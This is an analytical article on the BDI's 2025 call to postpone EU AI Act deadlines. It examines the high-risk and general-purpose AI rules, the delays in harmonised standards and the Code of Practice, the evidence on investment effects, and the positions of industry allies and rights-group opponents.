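# The German industry federation BDI's 2025 call to postpone EU AI Act obligations

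## The AI Act's deadlines and the documents companies were waiting for

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later, in stages. The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to postpone several of these starting dates, in most cases by 24 months, in its position paper of 15 July, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (BDI, 2025). It argued mainly that companies could not prepare without certain technical documents, which were late. The strength of this argument depends on which duties fell on whom and how much the missing documents would have helped companies.

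Companies cannot join the BDI directly. Its members are 38 sector associations, according to its *Members* page, and *Germany’s Employers’ Associations* (2023) says they range from the automotive industry to the sugar industry. They represent more than 100,000 companies with around eight million employees, according to the BDI's *Our mission Statement* (2023). Among these companies, a maker of machine tools, cars or medical scanners comes under the AI Act when it builds AI into a product that already has to pass safety rules. The BDI says the heaviest burden would fall on the automotive, machinery and medical equipment sectors. A firm in these sectors that works with a large language model will usually take another company's model and either use it unchanged or finetune it, which means training it a little further for a particular job.

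### The original timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). Article 113, in the version reproduced in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), phased in the Act's obligations over the next three years.

| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions of certain AI practices |
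| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex I |

A July 2026 amendment has since moved the last two dates. The BDI's paper gives both original dates as 1 August, a day early. Article 113 does not mention Annex III, so it fell by default under the general date of 2 August 2026, which covered everything without its own date.

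A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as a large language model, can be used for many tasks. Its provider must document the model, give information to the authorities and to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content and respect copyright. The heaviest duties apply to the few providers whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

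The GPAI rules took full effect later than the table suggests. In its questions and answers on the rules, the European Commission explained that it would start enforcing them with fines on 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market before August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

High-risk AI systems are subject to the AI Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Their providers must manage risks, use data of sufficient quality, keep logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before a system goes on sale, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets these requirements. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and puts the CE mark on the product. It must keep the declaration for ten years.

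### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act has two lists. One is a list of uses and the other a list of product laws.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. In the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, the employment entry covers recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The entry applies whatever the employer's industry, so Annex III can affect a BDI company through the software its personnel department uses, even if the company makes no AI products.

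Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. Section A has twelve, covering machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and other goods. Section B has eight, mostly covering vehicles, ships, railways and aviation.

Take an industrial press with an AI system that watches the work area and stops the machine when somebody reaches in. Machinery law stood in Section A when the BDI wrote its paper (the 2026 amendment took it out, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows). That alone did not make the press a high-risk case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions, and a system has to meet both:

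1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the listed laws, or it is a safety component of such a product.
2. The listed law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity.

A system is a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or limit harm, as with the safe stop on the press, or if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the maker intended. The European Commission gives the example of gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion in a boiler is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule does not count, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. Much of the AI in industrial products therefore falls outside the high-risk rules.

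If the press meets both conditions, the AI Act's requirements apply to it directly, alongside machinery law, and the assessment it already has to pass must also cover them.

Motor vehicles, unlike the press, come under Section B, and an authority has to approve each new model under the EU's type-approval regulation before it goes on sale. The AI Act's high-risk requirements reach the carmaker mainly through the vehicle rules, once the EU has written them in, rather than applying alongside that procedure. The BDI calls this the "more flexible" approach and wanted it for all of Annex I. August 2027 was therefore a firm deadline for the builder of the press but a much less definite one for the carmaker, although the BDI speaks for both.

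### How a harmonised standard comes about

Requirements such as "human oversight" or "robustness" are too general for an engineer to build from. EU product law has left such detail to standards since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to essential requirements, according to the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that specifies how to meet a legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how these standards are developed.

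The Commission begins with a standardisation request that sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

The request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. They had set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and they join through their national standards bodies. In Germany that is DIN, which the BDI's *Network* page names among the federation's national partners, so German industry has a way to take part in the drafting. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not write the text.

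When the committee has finished, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which requirement of the Act.

Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. An authority that doubts the product has to show that it breaks the law, whereas otherwise the company would have to show that it complies. The presumption extends only to those requirements, so following a standard on logging creates no presumption about training data. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have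 published but the Commission has not yet cited may help engineers, but it carries no presumption.

Other standards are no substitute for harmonised ones. Many companies know ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. In *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen*, Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies, treats harmonised standards as the central element of any legally certain way to meet the high-risk requirements.

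### What changes when the standard is missing

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Under Article 40, companies benefit from following them but face no penalty for ignoring them, and Article 43 provides for companies that have applied a standard only in part or not at all. A company without a standard can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what "robust" means for its product, write down why its solution is good enough, and accept the risk that an authority later disagrees.

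The European Commission's *Article 41* page describes a fallback, under which the Commission may write "common specifications" of its own. It must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed their deadline or delivered something inadequate. The Official Journal must also contain no suitable standard, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity, but a company may choose another technical solution if it can justify that the result is at least equivalent.

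For some products, a missing standard changes who carries out the conformity assessment, as well as the level of certainty. The original rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, differ by type of system.

In every area of Annex III except biometrics, providers assess their own systems through internal control, with or without a harmonised standard. The maker of recruitment software, for example, does not need an outside body to take part. A provider of a biometric system that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications, the provider has to use a notified body.

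Products under Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. Article 43 of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's high-risk requirements. A manufacturer that has always assessed its own products may therefore need a notified body solely because the AI standards are unfinished. It was disputed whether such products are high-risk at all, since the class includes only products that require third-party assessment. The BDI objected in a footnote to readings that treat outside assessment as mandatory even where the sector's law allows an internal one.

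The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* concludes that most high-risk systems rely on self-assessment and that outside control is necessary only in very limited cases. The institute criticises this because it fears weak oversight, but the finding also limits the argument for delay based on missing standards. Without a standard, providers of recruitment software face higher costs and more uncertainty, but they can still assess their own systems. The argument is stronger for BDI manufacturers whose sector law gives them the option of self-assessment.

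### The Code of Practice is a different instrument

The other document companies were waiting for, the Code of Practice, covers only GPAI models. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes it as detailing how to implement the Act's GPAI obligations. Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is responsible for getting such codes written, and standards bodies did not help lead the work. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts, who drafted the Code over three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants.

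The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and creates no new duties. A provider that signs gets a recognised way to show that it complies, and the AI Office concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the Code. The European Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

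Signing the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity. GPAI providers, too, would need a harmonised standard for that. Deloitte Legal's *Second AI Act Milestone as of August 2025* (2025) therefore describes the Code as an aid until one exists.

Few of the BDI's members would ever sign the Code, but it affects them indirectly because a manufacturer that builds a product on another firm's model depends on that firm's documentation. If the manufacturer fine-tunes the model, it also needs to know whether it has become a provider itself. The Commission left that question to separate guidelines on GPAI models.

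Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the GPAI duties began. If the Code was unfinished or inadequate by 2 August 2025, the Commission could set common rules itself. The deadline for the harmonised standards comes from the Commission's request to the standards bodies, not from the Act. The later steps mattered just as much to companies, because a standard was useful for Annex III only if it was drafted, published, reviewed by the Commission and cited in the Official Journal early enough for them to apply it before 2 August 2026.

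## What the BDI asked for and whether its argument holds

The BDI published its paper on 15 July 2025, five days after the Code of Practice appeared and eighteen days before the GPAI duties began. The Commission had announced a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, and the federation set out its wishes for most of them, from data protection to semiconductors. Four of its demands bear on when, or whether, parts of the AI Act should apply:

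- The dates for high-risk systems should move back by 24 months, to August 2028 for Annex III and August 2029 for Annex I.
- The GPAI duties should move back by 24 months, to August 2027.
- The EU should postpone or ease its digital laws in general until 36 months after the relevant standards are available.
- Products under Annex I should leave the AI Act.

The 24-month demands are fixed postponements, which move a deadline to a new calendar date. The 36-month demand is a standards-linked postponement, in which the 36 months start only when the standards are available. The BDI also asks for an exemption that would take Annex I products out of the Act. Manufacturers would not need a later deadline for exempt products, but the BDI does not say whether it wants the delay only in case the exemption is refused.

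It also describes the exemption in two ways. In one passage, the products leave the Act's scope, and any AI rules they need go into the law for their own sector. In another, Sections A and B of the annex merge under the Section B approach, so the Act's requirements still reach manufacturers, but later and through sector law. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025), published a month earlier, opens its case for moving Section A into sector law with an almost identical passage, so German industry groups shared this position.

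Cars are already in Section B, which for them means writing the AI requirements into the type-approval rules. The BDI objects that this would duplicate documents and audits without making anyone safer. Its broader argument for the exemption is that Annex I products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights yet face some of the most extensive duties. That may be true of rights, but the comparison leaves out the physical injuries that machines, lifts and medical devices can cause.

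### 24 months or 36?

The BDI wants the AI Act's transition periods to depend on the standards as well, but it does not explain how the 24 months and the 36 months fit together. The difference is large. Suppose the standards that a maker of recruitment software needs become available on 1 December 2026:

| Rule | Deadline | Time to apply the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | None: the deadline falls four months earlier |
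| Fixed postponement of 24 months | 2 August 2028 | 20 months |
| Standards-linked postponement of 36 months | 1 December 2029 | 36 months |

For Annex III, the two kinds of postponement give the same deadline only if the standards are available in August 2025, a few weeks after the BDI wrote. If the standards arrive after that, the deadline linked to them is the later of the two.

A fixed date lets companies and authorities plan, but it depends on a guess about when the standards will be ready, which could be wrong again. A deadline linked to the standards guarantees companies time to prepare, but it has no end date if the drafting gets stuck. Someone would also have to decide when the standards count as "available". The standards committee JTC 21 planned about 35 documents, so the preparation period could start with the first or the last of them, and on publication or on citation in the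 Official Journal. Industry experts help write these documents, so companies would gain some influence over when their obligations begin. Even if nobody delayed the work on purpose, they would have less reason to finish it quickly.

### How late the documents were

The BDI's case for postponing the high-risk rules depends on four claims: the guidance is late, companies cannot reasonably comply without it, keeping the dates would hold back investment, and postponement is the right remedy. The first claim is the easiest to check.

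The Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after its 2 May deadline. Providers therefore had it for 23 days before their duties began, instead of the three months planned in the Act. The Commission's guidelines on GPAI models followed on 18 July. Until then, according to BSA (2025), an alliance of software companies, many companies could not tell whether the August duties applied to them.

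The BDI's complaints about the Code were different because they concerned the draft's content. Its *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 31 March 2025 called the reporting and compliance burdens heavy and costly, especially for industrial uses of AI, and said the draft gave inadequate guidance on how to comply with the Act. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* links the Code's delay to similar discontent in industry.

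In July the BDI again criticised substance, calling the computing threshold for systemic risk arbitrary. It also feared that responsibility would shift from the makers of models to the companies that finetune them. The BDI did not give the Code's lateness as a reason for postponement in its July paper, and it does not appear to have done so elsewhere between May and July 2025. Other campaigners did, including the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which told the Commission on 5 June that August was too soon while the Code and other guidelines were missing, as IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reports.

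The BDI's demand on GPAI therefore has little support. Missing standards cannot justify it, since by March 2025 the Commission had not requested any for GPAI models (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel 2025, *European AI Standards*). Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply anyway, so the demand would mainly have helped providers of newer models. It could also have hurt BDI members. A machine builder with a new language model in its product might have had to wait two more years for a legal right to the provider's documentation.

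For high-risk systems the delay was much longer. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards by 30 April 2025, which allowed 23 months. European standards take a median of 28.5 months from request to completion, according to a CEN figure that Kilian and colleagues cite, so the first deadline was optimistic. In Table.Media's *AI Act why companies are impatiently waiting for AI standards* (2024), Filiz Elmas of DIN still expected drafts by the end of 2024 and finished standards by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Kilian and colleagues expected the Commission to move its deadline to 31 August 2025.

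The committee's own forecasts were worse. Kilian and colleagues collected the dates on which it expected to vote on its main texts:

| Standard | Forecast vote |
|---|---|
| Quality and governance of datasets | 18 June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 July 2026 |
| Quality management | 29 July 2026 |
| Logging | 29 September 2026 |
| Risk management | 30 September 2026 |

The Commission's review after the vote can take several more months. The standards on logging and risk management were therefore going to miss the Annex III date of 2 August 2026 even without further delays, and this was predictable months before the BDI wrote its paper. The Annex I date of August 2027 was also tight. If the Commission cited the last of the standards around the start of 2027, manufacturers would have had about seven months left.

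The delay came partly from the task itself. The committee needs consensus among several hundred experts on standards meant to serve every industry, and it had to write new standards where international ones did not fit the Act. Conflict also slowed the work. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance.

The BDI was right that the standards were late. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The announcement came almost 18 months after the first delivery date and 11 weeks after the original Annex III deadline, and quality management is only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request.

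### Complying without a standard

According to Peter's *Between Ambition and Reality*, the consumer organisation ANEC objected to postponement, arguing that harmonised standards are only voluntary aids and the law can apply without them. This is legally correct, and it rules out any claim that compliance was impossible.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the alternatives can be difficult in practice. The European Court of Justice acknowledged this in March 2024 in the Malamud case, which concerned free access to such standards. It held that they are part of EU law, partly because a company may find it hard to prove conformity in another way, such as with an expert's opinion, because of the administrative difficulty and extra cost. Kilian and colleagues add that authorities may come to distrust a company that has not followed the standard. That concern applies mostly after a standard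 is published, since no company can follow one that does not yet exist.

The more immediate risk is that companies will have to do the work twice. A maker of recruitment software might test its system for bias with its own method in the spring of 2026, then find in December that the new standard requires different measurements. It would have to repeat the tests and rewrite the documentation, or defend its own method without the presumption of conformity. Bitkom's *Status and Challenges in the Standardization of High-Risk Requirements* (2024) warns of such costly adjustments and of delayed product launches.

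Bitkom also points out that companies outside the standards committees, which are most of those affected, cannot read the drafts and so cannot reduce the risk by working from an early version. The European Ombudsman was still pressing for more openness in November 2026 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). BDI members have better access than most, through DIN, but a small supplier may have nobody to spare for committee work.

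The BDI also argues, though only briefly, that member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the Act, and that several of the Act's terms, including "high-risk", still needed interpretation. A company can design its own robustness test, but it is harder to plan anything without knowing whether its product is high-risk, and the Commission published draft guidelines on that question only in 2026. A company could therefore have complied by the original dates, but at a higher cost and with a real chance of having to start again.

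### The evidence on investment

The BDI says many companies will postpone investments in high-risk AI systems if the dates don't change, because the legal uncertainty is too great. It gives no figures. Two interview studies come closest to testing the claim, but Robert Kilian is an author of both, and the KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry's association, was involved in both.

For the first, Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications in fields from mobility and finance to healthcare and manufacturing, including Mistral, the French maker of language models, and Helsing, a defence company. The researchers calculated that companies would have about six months between the citation of the standards and the Annex III deadline, but would need at least twelve. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the time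 for a single standard at six to twelve months and the yearly cost of compliance for small and medium-sized companies at about €200,000 or more.

The six-month figure was based on the Commission citing the standards around the beginning of 2026, which the committee's own forecasts already contradicted, so the study understated the timing problem. Its cost figures call for more caution, because they are estimates by companies that had not yet borne the costs and would like to see them reduced. The study also covers the defence sector, which is mostly outside the Act. Its authors have interests in the matter too. Kilian sits on the board of the KI Bundesverband and runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, where Ebel also works. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, an investment firm. Most importantly, figures on time and cost don't show that companies will invest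 less, since a company may pay €200,000 a year and still build the product.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) addressed the question more directly in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the white paper with support from the KI Bundesverband. Costas led the empirical part, which consisted of 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers sought a range of views, so they included civil society groups as well as companies such as SAP, BMW and the forklift maker Jungheinrich.

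Part of what companies reported supports the BDI. Some limited or avoided high-risk AI even where this meant losing business. Others said that customers and investors were hesitant and that repeated legal checks lengthened development. Companies called for later deadlines because the standards and guidance were not finished.

Yet Hacker and colleagues concluded that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, not with the AI Act itself. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and existing German risk-management rules for banks at about 90 percent. Makers of medical devices saw two sets of rules that might conflict. Most participants welcomed the Act's aims, and many companies were already preparing for it. If overlap is the bigger problem, postponing the obligations would not solve it. The finding supports the BDI's request to regulate industrial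 products through sector law more than its request for 24 more months.

Given their size and kind, the samples in both studies can show that companies held back, but not how many did or how much money was at stake. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a study of German AI startups, found that compliance costs had not affected funding, at least not yet. Startups are not typical BDI companies, and investors may react later. The claim that "many" companies would postpone investment remains plausible but unmeasured.

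### Postponement and its alternatives

Late standards do not by themselves make delay the best answer. The Commission could have given companies interim guidance, enforced the rules leniently at first, or simplified the obligations.

The Act's stopgap, common specifications, is hard to use. As Kilian and colleagues explain, the Commission may not adopt them if it expects a standard within the time it would need to do so. A committee that is always a few months from finishing can therefore block the fallback without ever producing a standard. Ordinary guidance is not subject to this condition, and several people whom Hacker and colleagues interviewed preferred practical instructions to reopening the law. The white paper suggests documentation templates, worked examples of bias tests, and circular letters that bind the authorities. These would have lowered the cost of preparing, but they would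 not have given companies a presumption of conformity.

Other industry groups proposed lenient enforcement as the remedy for the late Code. Bitkom asked for a grace period in June 2025, and in August BSA urged the Commission to take the short notice into account when using its powers. For GPAI providers, lenient enforcement fits the problem well because the Act already delayed fines until August 2026.

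It fits high-risk systems less well, because a promise not to fine anyone does not make a doubtful declaration of conformity true. Leniency can also put diligent firms at a disadvantage. Maria Zerhusen of the company Empion told Hacker and colleagues that firms which take the Act seriously spend heavily on compliance, while others ignore it because no authority enforces it.

The BDI also asked for simpler duties, which would address the burden itself. It wanted shorter technical documentation with templates, and an exemption for most AI services that companies supply within their own group. Such changes are permanent, whereas a postponement delays the Act's protections without weakening them. They also take time to negotiate, and Parliament and the member states would have had to agree on their substance before August 2026. A postponement required agreement only on a new date. The EU had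 already postponed a product law, the Medical Devices Regulation, by a year in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Some postponement for Annex III was therefore reasonable by the summer of 2025, because the standards were going to miss the deadline and the alternatives solved only part of the problem. Those reasons do not determine how long the postponement should be. Kilian and colleagues asked for at least 12 months. Hacker and colleagues did not consider the Act the main obstacle, but they proposed moving the high-risk rules to August 2027 and their enforcement to August 2028.

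The BDI's 24-month postponement would leave companies at least a year if the standards arrived by August 2027. That margin is defensible given how often the standards' dates had slipped, and the BDI's *Digital Fitness Check* later based the same demand on the estimate of at least 12 months per standard. The BDI gives no such basis for the 36 months, which are three times the minimum in the interview study.

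## Allies, opponents and the Commission's refusal in July 2025

The BDI joined a campaign that was already several weeks old. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU until the end of June 2025, proposed a "stop the clock" measure for the AI Act when ministers met on 6 June. The EU had already used such a measure to delay companies' sustainability duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Czechia wanted to postpone every part of the Act that did not yet apply by two years, IAPP reported, whereas Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said the task was to synchronise the clocks, not to stop them. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish proposal the same day (Helzer and Torres, 2025). By late June the idea was also gaining support in Germany, according to Stieffatre's *‘AI Act’*, a report for the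 news service Agence Europe.

### How long a pause, and for which duties

The most open-ended demands came from CCIA Europe and a group of European technology executives, founders and investors. CCIA Europe, whose mostly American members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked EU leaders to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place" in its statement of 26 June, *AI Act* (2025). It was most concerned about the GPAI duties, which were five weeks away while the Code of Practice was still unfinished. It did not specify the length of the halt, list the missing elements or name anyone to decide when they were complete. On 1 July the executives, founders and investors asked for a pause until there was legal clarity, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

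Two days later, the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business alliance led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the GPAI and the high-risk duties.

The German associations were more selective. ZVEI, which represents the electrical and digital industry, published its demands on 19 June in *Verschlankung des AI Acts* ("Slimming down the AI Act"). It wanted the high-risk deadlines to run from the publication of the harmonised standards and considered 24 months from that day realistic. As a fallback, if the dates did not change, it wanted the EU to let manufacturers assess their own products until the standards existed, so that a missing standard would not force them to hire a notified body. For GPAI, it asked for no delay, only that the duties fall on the original makers of language models and not on the companies that use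 or fine-tune them.

In June, Bitkom asked for at least 24 more months for high-risk systems. For GPAI, it asked only for a grace period in which signatories could put the Code into practice. BusinessEurope, the European business federation, made the same two requests on 17 July, according to MLex's *EU digital rulebook needs to be simplified, trade association says* (2025).

| Who | GPAI | High-risk systems |
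|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, June | Grace period for the Code | At least 24 months |
| ZVEI, 19 June | No delay | 24 months from publication of the standards |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Until the missing elements are in place | Until the missing elements are in place |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Two years | Two years |
| BDI, 15 July | 24 months | 24 months, with transition periods linked to standards |
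| BusinessEurope, 17 July | Grace period for the Code | Two years |

Most of the BDI's allies settled on two years for high-risk systems, but the resulting deadline depended on when the two years began. ZVEI wanted to count from the point when the standards were available. Bitkom did not expect the full set before December 2026, so under ZVEI's rule the duties would have started in December 2028 at the earliest. The BDI wanted August 2028 for Annex III and August 2029 for Annex I. A machine builder, whose products fall under Annex I, would therefore have had to comply sooner under ZVEI's rule than under the BDI's, unless the standards were delayed again or ZVEI also succeeded in having such products removed from the Act.

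The campaign was divided on GPAI. The BDI, like the Champions letter, called for a full two-year postponement, while Bitkom, ZVEI and BusinessEurope asked for less.

### Who signed the Champions letter

Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list grew. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) cited a Financial Times count of 44 chief executives, and AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries, all of which are among the 58 on the initiative's website. Those 58 represent 52 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, and six associations or alliances, none of which is the BDI.

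Robert Kilian, who signed for the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), is also an author of both interview studies on how the Act affects companies. Those studies are some of the best available evidence for the delay he was campaigning for.

Christian Bruch signed as head of Siemens Energy, which has been a separate company since 2020. China Daily shortened the name to "Siemens", but Siemens itself did not sign. SAP belongs to the initiative but did not sign either, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

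Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, and Christian Klein, the head of SAP, called for a revision of the AI Act and the laws that overlap with it in an interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which Reuters summarises in *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). Busch declined to support an open letter asking for a delay because it did not go far enough. Reuters says companies such as Alphabet and Meta signed the letter, but neither is on the Champions list, so Busch may have meant a different one. Klein wanted the EU to reform the rules on access to data first, and Reuters does not report his view on a delay.

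### The same sentences in three papers

The associations shared both a position on the treatment of industrial products and the wording they used to argue for it. The Annex I section of the BDI's July paper repeats most of the corresponding section in Bitkom's June paper, with occasional word changes. The shared text includes the account of the problem, the warning about overstretched notified bodies, three paragraphs on cars and most of the proposed solution. Some of the same sentences appear in *Digital simplification package* (2025), a June paper from DIGITALEUROPE, the European association of the digital industry.

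Bitkom objects to writing AI requirements into the approval rules for vehicles and concludes that the EU should delete the vehicle laws from Annex I. The BDI's section makes the same objection but leaves out that conclusion, so it criticises the Section B approach for cars and, in the next paragraph, recommends it for everything else. The BDI also adds to Bitkom's text the claim that Annex I products pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights.

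The overlap does not show who wrote the sentences first. The three associations endorsed one analysis, so their papers do not count as three independent assessments. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) later described the June recommendations as reflecting "broad industry consensus". That fairly describes their support, but it does not make the analysis more accurate.

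### The case against delay

On 9 July, the day before the Code appeared, 43 organisations and nine individuals sent the Commission EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. The other signatories included the consumer bodies BEUC and ANEC, Amnesty International, the European Disability Forum and EPSU, a federation of public service unions.

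Opponents of a delay argued that it would undermine accountability and rights already in EU law. For example, makers of recruitment software would have had to control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible from August 2026. If these duties were delayed by two years, applicants could miss out on jobs in that time because of software that nobody had to check under the Act.

Industry had a partial answer. In its July paper, the BDI rejected any simplification that reduces people's rights. In October, ZVEI's *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* noted that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires impact assessments and information for the people concerned when AI selects staff or decides on public benefits. But those duties fall on whoever controls the personal data, usually the employer, while the AI Act puts its main duties on the maker of the software,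 who is better placed to test it. The BDI's 24-month postponement would have suspended the AI Act's recruitment rules, even though the BDI recognised that they protect people, since it left recruitment out of the exemption it wanted for AI services within a corporate group.

The letter also warned that a delay could lead to weaker rules. Its signatories said the Commission's first simplification package of 2025 had severely weakened the sustainability laws it was meant to simplify, and they asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. The Champions letter gave them good reason to worry, because its signatories wanted the two years partly "for further simplification of the new rules". IAPP quotes the business leaders as saying that theirs was "not a call for delay for delay's sake", but those words do not appear in the published letter. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at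 Pinsent Masons, stressed that the business leaders accepted the need for AI rules and were concerned about legal certainty. They could still have wanted lighter rules, as the opponents feared.

The opponents wrote that "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible" for the delay in the standards, and found it especially regrettable that companies now used the delay as an argument. Industry experts do play a large part in drafting the standards. But the Commission's first deadline was shorter than such work usually takes, so the standards would probably have been late even if every expert had wanted them quickly. The criticism applies better to Bitkom's further demand to delete the article that lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are missing. Bitkom argued that the mere possibility of such specifications discourages companies from investing in standards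 work. Without the article, though, the Commission would have no substitute that carries a presumption of conformity, however late the standards committee was.

Another objection was that a pause would favour companies that had waited over competitors that had prepared early. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* in early July that many organisations were already building programmes to govern their use of AI because their business required it. Eduardo Ustaran, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told IAPP that companies should keep working towards compliance during any pause. Their work would keep its value if the same rules applied later, but some of it would be wasted if the EU used the pause to change them. The objection is weaker for high-risk systems, because companies that prepared without standards already risked having to redo the work.

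According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, thought the Commission was putting the interests of large technology companies before fundamental rights. His criticism fits CCIA Europe's campaign on general-purpose AI better than the German associations' main demand, since the high-risk duties also fall on makers of machines and medical devices.

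In the European Parliament, the objections were more about the length of a delay. The Irish member Michael McNamara found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needs. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still thought the EU should implement the Act as well as it could, and that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

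### "No pause", with an exception in view

The day after the Champions letter, a Bloomberg reporter at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) asked when the Commission would decide on stopping the clock. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause".

Regnier said the Commission was legally bound to enforce the deadlines because Parliament and the member states had written them into the Act. The Commission cannot suspend a deadline by itself, but it can propose an amendment to do so, so his blunt refusal did not rule out a later postponement. In the same answer, he mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for that package, according to IAPP.

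Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, had been more open to a delay. At the ministers' meeting in June, she said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. According to Pinsent Masons, she told Politico in the week of Regnier's briefing that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that the decision would depend on the standards.

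At the briefing, another reporter cited Virkkunen as also saying in the interview that the standards would be ready the following month and that companies should then have a year to comply. The reporter pointed out that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026. Regnier said only that they would be ready when they were ready. The reporter's date and Virkkunen's promise of a year together already implied a postponement, because standards finished in the summer of 2026 would give companies until the summer of 2027, a year after the Annex III deadline.

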